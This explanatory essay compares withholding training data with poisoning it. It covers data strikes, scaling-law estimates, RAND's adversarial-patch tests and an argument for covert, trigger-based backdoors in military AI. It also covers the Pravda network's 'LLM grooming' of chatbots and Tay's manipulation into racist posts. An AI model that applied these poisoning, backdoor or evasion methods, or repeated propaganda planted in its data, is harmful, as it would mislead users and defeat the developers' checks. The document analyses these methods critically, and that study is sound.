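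For an illustrator who only wants her work left out of training, blocking has a large advantage over poisoning. It works even if nobody else takes part, and no later program can extract a picture that the company never received. A company that can clean a picture treated with Nightshade might still train on it. But blocking requires a host that offers it, and she may have no control over what crawlers can see on a social network. Poisoning may be her only option there, short of taking the pictures down.

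### Data strikes against recommender systems

People can also withhold data to put pressure on a company, but then the damage to its model matters. *Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term "data strike" for users withholding their data by leaving a service, using it less, or using it with privacy tools. In 2019, Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such strikes on a film recommendation system by removing some users' ratings and measuring how much worse the recommendations became.

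A recommender is a promising target because it needs data about each person it serves. Suppose personal recommendations score 100 on some measure of quality, and a general list of popular films scores 80. If 30% of users go on strike and the system can only offer them the general list, average quality falls to

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94

The other 70% may also get slightly worse recommendations, because the system has fewer people to compare them with. But most of the loss in this example falls on the strikers, and it hurts the company mainly if they use the service less as a result.

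A strike also takes effect only when the company retrains its model. *Data Leverage* notes that a strike's success therefore depends on how well regulations can force companies to retrain or delete models that learned from the withdrawn data. It also suggests that strikers could predict their impact from studies of how a model's performance depends on the amount of training data.

Users can also alter their data instead of removing it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studied fans who place a chosen song at particular points in their own playlists so that a music service will recommend it more often. The fans need very little knowledge of the model, and their playlists remain pleasant to use. A group that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could make the system recommend the song many times more often than songs that appeared about as frequently in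 the data. Fans could not promote a song this way by withholding their playlists, however many took part.

### How much text would people have to withhold?

For language models, a formula from Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a rough idea of what a strike could achieve. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

predicted loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

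The first number is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. For the largest model in the 250-document experiment, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.8172 + 0.1464 + 0.1392 = 2.1028

Only the last term depends on the text. Halving D multiplies that term by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29, raising it to 0.1794, so the predicted loss rises by 0.040, or about 2%. The table also gives the corresponding perplexity.

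| Share of text withheld | Tokens left (billions) | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 2.103 | 8.19 |
| 1% | 257 | 2.103 | 8.19 |
| 5% | 247 | 2.105 | 8.21 |
| 10% | 234 | 2.108 | 8.23 |
| 50% | 130 | 2.143 | 8.52 |
| 90% | 26 | 2.287 | 9.84 |

A publisher that withdrew a billion tokens, a very large archive, would raise the predicted loss by only 0.0002. Even if every company had obeyed the robots.txt restrictions on 5% of C4, losing that much text would have had little effect. Withholding general text therefore requires very wide participation. Each site owner bears all the downsides of blocking, such as fewer visitors from AI search tools, but a single refusal does too little damage for the company to notice.

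The company could also make up for the missing text. According to the formula, a model with about 33 billion parameters would do as well on half the text as the 13-billion-parameter model does on all of it. The computing needed for training grows roughly with N × D, so the extra cost would be about a quarter:

(33 × 130) ÷ (13 × 260) ≈ 1.27

The larger model would cost more to run afterwards, but a company might find that cheaper than paying half the web for licences.

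Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained the formula by correcting an influential one from 2022. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart. The original formula fitted these results poorly, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early and the 2022 paper had rounded the formula's numbers. The correction makes little difference here. Halving the text raises the predicted loss by 0.040 with the corrected formula and by 0.050 with the original, unrounded numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the original study's advice on balancing model size and data held up well.

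The formula fails when hardly any text is left. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had much higher losses than comparable runs. A model with 13 billion parameters would fall below that level only if strikers withheld about 98% of its text. The formula also treats all text as equally useful, but a large share of the best-maintained sites restrict crawlers. Losing their text would probably hurt a model more than losing the same amount at random.

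### Text and pictures without a substitute

A model's average loss over all text barely reflects how well it knows a subject that makes up a tiny part of that text. Suppose the members of a trade association wrote everything available about one kind of machine, 10 million tokens in all. If they withheld it, the formula would predict an increase in loss of about 0.000002, but the model would know almost nothing about the machine. When O'Brien and colleagues removed biology texts, they saw the same contrast between general scores, which barely changed, and knowledge of the removed subject.

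The scarcity that Nightshade exploits can therefore also help people who withhold data. A few hundred artists could not noticeably reduce the world's supply of dog pictures, but they might hold most of the pictures in an unusual style. They would still have to withhold those pictures before companies collected them, and prevent others from reposting them.

News is harder to replace because a company cannot collect reports before they are published. A newspaper that blocks crawlers cannot take back the articles a company already has, but it can withhold every new one. If the company's system looks up pages to answer questions about current events, the block takes effect immediately. The company may still find the main facts in other newspapers, unless they block it too or the report was exclusive.

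Owners of scarce material could poison it instead of withholding it, since there would be few clean copies to offset the false ones. But the model might then give wrong answers about the owners' own field to people who rely on it. A publisher that has withheld its archive can license it at any time, but poisoning its public pages would complicate a later sale, because it would have to persuade the buyer that the licensed copies were clean.

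## The military choice between covert poisoning and blunter means

Armed forces use AI to search images and intercepted signals for enemy equipment, which gives their opponents a reason to interfere with it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested subtle and crude ways of doing this side by side in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND. The study concerns input data, not poisoning, but some of its reasoning also applies to training data.

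### Hiding a target from three kinds of sensor

In RAND's scenario, US forces use cameras, imaging radar and receivers that pick up communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. These sensors produce far more material than people can examine, so AI searches each stream, another program combines the findings, and people check whatever the system flags. The enemy wants the system to miss the asset, because people will then probably never look at the images that show it.

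To find out how much the enemy would need to know, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Xu and colleagues also used. It classified 73% of test images correctly. The researchers then altered images with a standard method that calculates how the loss depends on each pixel and shifts the pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

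altered pixel = original pixel + small step × sign of the gradient for that pixel

An adversary with a copy of the model can calculate this gradient directly. Anyone else has to train a substitute model and hope that whatever works against the substitute also works against the real one.

| What the adversary has | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
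| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even an adversary who knew nothing about the model could make it nearly useless. The researchers suspect that a close substitute may have been easy to train because the photographs were so uniform. They repeated the last test with a substitute trained on blurred images, to imitate an enemy with different cameras, and accuracy still fell to 20%. They caution that results will vary by case, and advise the US Department of Defense to test the models it uses.

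In this test, the adversary could change every pixel after the camera had taken the picture, but an enemy in the field can usually change only the scene in front of the camera.

### A Jeep in the desert

The researchers therefore tried the attack outdoors. They designed colourful patches to confuse three models that find vehicles in aerial images, and assumed the enemy knew everything about those models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. They then printed the patches, attached some to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet.

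The printed patches confused the models only below about 100 feet, because above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Military aircraft may watch from much further away, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field. An enemy might paint a patch that large beside a fixed installation, but a vehicle could not carry one.

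Video makes hiding harder still. If a patch worked in 99% of frames and the camera recorded 30 frames a second, the model would still recognise the vehicle in

0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames per second

or once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is often enough to follow it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the errors would probably cluster and leave longer gaps.

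### Crude methods on radar and radio

Cheap methods did not always work either. A corner reflector is a metal shape that sends radar straight back and shows up as a bright spot. When the researchers added simulated reflectors to vehicles in radar images, a model's detection score fell from 57% to 32%, but it recovered to 56% after they retrained the model on images with reflectors. Bright spots also attract attention, so the researchers consider reflectors a poor choice for hiding something.

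The researchers considered transmitters that put noise or false objects into a radar image more promising, because these can fool people as well as AI. An enemy with such a transmitter has no reason to settle for changes that fool only the AI. The researchers did not test this method, which requires tracking the radar accurately.

The clearest result in favour of crude methods came from a test of a speaker-identification program with recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

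| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated, barely audible noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording measures the sound. Lowering it by 10% did a lot of damage, though a listener would not notice the difference. The method is crude in that it requires no knowledge of the program.

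The comparison is somewhat unfair because the inventors of the calculated noise designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech, not programs that identify speakers. The researchers confirmed that it could fool a transcription program every time, but it required complete knowledge of the program and stopped working once they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. In another trial, radio transmission added so much static that the AI could not transcribe even unaltered recordings. Crude changes were easier to detect afterwards. The researchers also noted that newer calculated attacks had begun to work through the air in quiet laboratories.

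Zhang and colleagues concluded that calculated attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out in the field, while conventional methods can be cheaper, more practical and often more effective. The study did not cover decoys, which are meant to make the AI detect targets that are not there.

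### What an intruder could do instead

The RAND scenario assumes that the enemy cannot get into US computers. Zhang and colleagues observe that an intruder could subtly alter data and remain inside the network, but could also launch "more-destructive attacks". They did not test which option would serve the intruder better.

The same usually applies to someone who breaks into a store of training data. With live images, an intruder could replace today's picture of a site with last week's, taken before the asset arrived. This requires no knowledge of the AI and might fool a human analyst too. The intruder may still prefer small changes, because obvious destruction will probably lead the victim to discover the break-in and block further access.

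*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) also argues that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones for an adversary who already has access. An intruder could, for example, slow the system down or flood it with false alarms. The paper, by two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is a survey that cites the earlier RAND study and other work, so it adds expert judgement more than new evidence.

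An attacker may need to know little about machine learning. In late 2022, for example, someone published a malicious software package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The standard installation program gave priority to the public package over the real one, so some developers installed the attacker's version, which collected user names and private files. The package reached computers used to build models, though it did not corrupt any models.

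### The argument for slow, covert poisoning

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer expressing his own views, takes the opposite position in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He wants the United States to secretly poison the training data of opponents' military AI, starting in peacetime. A poisoned model might mistake US vehicles for something else or misread the terrain. He argues that existing covert-action law allows this if the president approves the operation and Congress is notified.

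Conti prefers gradual poisoning because opponents look for anomalies, and small distortions that build up over time are more likely to escape notice. He also favours backdoors that stay inactive until particular conditions arise. Secrecy lets the United States deny involvement and avoid open confrontation. He expects poisoning to cost little compared with what the victim would spend finding and repairing the damage.

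He also thinks poisoning could work by undermining confidence, since commanders who distrust their AI may hesitate or return to slower human analysis. But this benefit conflicts with secrecy, because hidden errors do the most damage while commanders trust the system, and commanders lose trust only once they suspect something. The adversary could benefit first from the hidden errors and then from the distrust, but the distrust would largely end the benefit from the errors.

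The claim about cost is also doubtful. Conti says the surest method is to recruit an engineer who works on the opponent's AI, but he calls this the most difficult and riskiest option. Such a recruit could probably destroy data too, and Conti does not compare poisoning with destruction. He also gives no example of anyone poisoning a military AI system. fast16 is a partial precedent, but it altered calculations instead of training data, and nobody has shown publicly how much it achieved.

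Conti admits several risks:

- Opponents are developing defences, such as checking where data came from and monitoring models for unusual behaviour.
- They could poison American systems in return. He considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.
- If a poisoned system harmed civilians, the opponent could blame the United States, especially if it found evidence of interference.
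- An opponent might keep using a damaged system because it was still destructive.
- Poisoning could weaken trust in AI worldwide.

To limit harm to civilians, he recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This would be hard to guarantee, because the adversary cannot test the finished model and may not know where else the victim will use it. A jammer has a practical advantage because its operator can switch it off, while false records are hard to recall once an opponent has trained a model on them and copied it.

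### What states are known to have done

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) regards states as the most capable adversaries. He describes their operations as patient, persistent and easy to deny, and says they often use contractors. He partly relies on Conti for this, so his account does not independently confirm Conti's. He also cites the RAND study among his sources for the claim that poisoned data could make military systems miss enemy forces, but that study did not examine poisoning.

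The memorandum describes four prominent cases. Two are research demonstrations, Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains and Wikipedia and an experiment on predicting doses of a blood-thinning drug. In the third, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages in 2016. The manipulation was crude and obvious, and Microsoft shut Tay down within 16 hours of its launch. Only the fourth, Russia's Pravda network, involves a state, and none involves a military system.

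Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's head of software acquisition, said in 2024 that she feared an adversary might poison the algorithms that inform battlefield decisions. But she added, "I don't think our data is poisoned now", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. The lack of known military cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a successful operation would stay hidden and a victim that found one might not disclose it.

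Hershkovitz argues that states might also prefer subtle methods because they could plant a backdoor whose trigger appears only in wartime, such as a pattern on military vehicles or a particular kind of radio interference. Peacetime tests would not set it off, and the system might fail just when commanders relied on it most. He also argues that errors in satellite systems could last for months because it is often hard to check their output on the ground.

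A visual trigger would face the same problem as RAND's patches, however, because it works only if the camera can capture it clearly. The backdoor must also survive every retraining before the state needs it, and the state may have no way to check that it still works.

### Russia's Pravda network and chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites publishing pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, says that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. Investigators later estimated that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. This tactic, which some people call "LLM grooming", resembles the attacks that add false records, but it is carried out on a huge scale and with little effort to hide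 it.

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Hershkovitz adds that Wikipedia contained more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions, and concludes that the operation successfully poisons training data.

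The evidence does not establish that chatbots learned the false claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and NewsGuard itself describes the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, so they may have found the false articles through search instead. Links on Wikipedia show that false material could have entered training data, but not what a model learned from it. To test whether training was the source, researchers could turn off web search or compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

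*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found much less repetition of disinformation. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). Pulse-Z quotes the researchers as saying most of those references were there to debunk the claims.

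The references came mainly in answers to questions about subjects that mainstream news had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the references better than deliberate manipulation does. A chatbot may use a dubious site because it finds little else. They also argue that NewsGuard got its high figure by asking about obscure subjects in very specific terms. Their own study was small, and they say in an appendix that all four chatbots could search the web, so the study can't establish what the models learned in training either.

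The two explanations are compatible. Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, argues that the studies do not contradict each other because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce. Lawfare, a national security publication, points out that disinformation can exploit these gaps. Propagandists might deliberately look for neglected subjects and fill the gaps, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so.

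A data void has much the same effect as withholding the true records. A few false articles can dominate a model's answer because nothing competes with them, and the propagandist doesn't have to delete anything. Reputable publishers that block AI crawlers may unintentionally create more of these gaps. Better coverage of neglected subjects would help whether or not anyone is exploiting the gaps.

Developers can also remove the network's articles before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers filtered out the network's domains, along with others sanctioned under EU law. They knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. The network's known domains are easy to block because it makes little effort to hide, but a domain filter will miss new sites and copies of the same claims elsewhere.

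### Jamming satellite navigation or sending false signals

Satellite navigation is a more familiar example of the difference between denying data and falsifying them. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with noise (jamming). An adversary can also transmit imitation signals (spoofing). If a false signal arrives a millionth of a second later than the real one would, the satellite seems about 300 metres further away.

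| | Jamming | False signals |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A transmitter that produces noise on the right frequency | A transmitter that imitates several satellites with precise timing |
| Knowledge | The frequency, which is public | The signal format and, to be convincing, roughly where the target is and how it is moving |
| Visibility | The receiver usually shows that it has lost its position | The receiver may appear to work normally |
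| Effect | No position while the noise lasts | A wrong position, which the adversary can partly choose |

The format of basic civilian signals is public, so an adversary can imitate them with fairly cheap equipment. Military signals are encrypted, so an adversary without the key cannot generate new ones, but it may be able to record real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

Some false navigation signals are obvious. A ship's crew will notice if their reported position suddenly jumps to an airport. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one is harder to spot, but the adversary has to match the ship's real movements closely. The crew can also check the reported position against motion sensors, radar or landmarks, much as a developer might compare training data with an independent source.

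Whether jamming or a false signal does more harm depends on the victim's backup navigation. A crew that loses its position knows to switch to the backup, so jamming achieves little if the backup is good. A convincing false signal could then do more damage, because the crew may not realise that they need the backup. If they have no backup, jamming alone could force them to abandon their task, and the adversary would gain little from the extra work of deceiving them.

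Jamming and false signals can also affect training data. Suppose a drone photographs the ground and records its position for a developer to use later in training a model to navigate by landmarks. Jamming would leave some photographs without positions, and the developer could discard them. False signals would give photographs the wrong positions. If these were all off by the same distance in the same direction, the errors would not cancel out as those from random labels do, and the model would learn them.

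### Slow damage compared with a sudden outage

A simple model with invented numbers shows when gradual damage does more harm than an outage. Let d be the share of a system's usefulness that covert interference destroys each day, so that d = 1 means total loss. Suppose that the chance of the victim discovering the interference on any given day is

h + kd

Here h is the chance that a routine check finds the interference even if it does no damage, and k measures how readily the damage gives it away. Discovery takes 1 ÷ (h + kd) days on average, so the average total damage, in days' worth of lost use, is

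d ÷ (h + kd)

With h = 0.002 and k = 0.5, this gives:

| What the adversary does | Average time until discovery | Days' worth of lost use |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 0.1% of the system's usefulness each day | 400 days | 0.40 |
| Destroys 1% each day | 143 days | 1.43 |
| Destroys 5% each day | 37 days | 1.85 |
| Destroys 20% each day | 10 days | 1.96 |
| Disables the system, and the victim restores it in 1 day | At once | 1 |
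| Disables the system, and the victim restores it in 14 days | At once | 14 |

Increasing the daily damage from 1% to 5% adds less than half a day to the total, because the victim notices much sooner. The total can never exceed 1/k, which is two days here, so an outage of more than two days does more harm than covert damage of any size. But if the victim can restore the system from a backup in a day, covert damage of 1% a day does more harm than the outage.

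The result depends heavily on k. If the victim were ten times slower to notice damage, k would be 0.05 and the limit would rise to 20 days. Damage of 5% a day would then cause an average loss of 11.1 days. At 20% a day, the average loss would be 16.7 days, which is more than the 14-day outage would cause. A satellite system whose reports nobody can check might have a very low k.

The model treats every day as equally important, which ignores targeted aims. A backdoor that does no damage before a war has d = 0, so only routine checks can reveal it. With h = 0.002, it has a 48% chance of staying hidden for a year:

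(1 − 0.002)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48

If it then disabled the system for one day, this would count in the model as one day of lost use, even if that day decided a battle.

The model also leaves out deniability and retaliation. A state that openly destroys an opponent's data may provoke retaliation that does it more harm than the attack did good. Covert poisoning reduces that risk only while the opponent remains unsure who was responsible. Lost trust could add to the damage from either method, since commanders may avoid a system long after engineers have repaired it.

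The model's most important omission may be cleanup, because it assumes that all damage stops on discovery. If finding the false records and retraining the system kept it out of use for 20 days, the total loss from covert damage of 1% a day would be 21.43 days, more than the 14-day outage. For attacks on input data, Zhang and colleagues expect countermeasures to take days to weeks to develop, new software to take hours to install, and staff training to take weeks.
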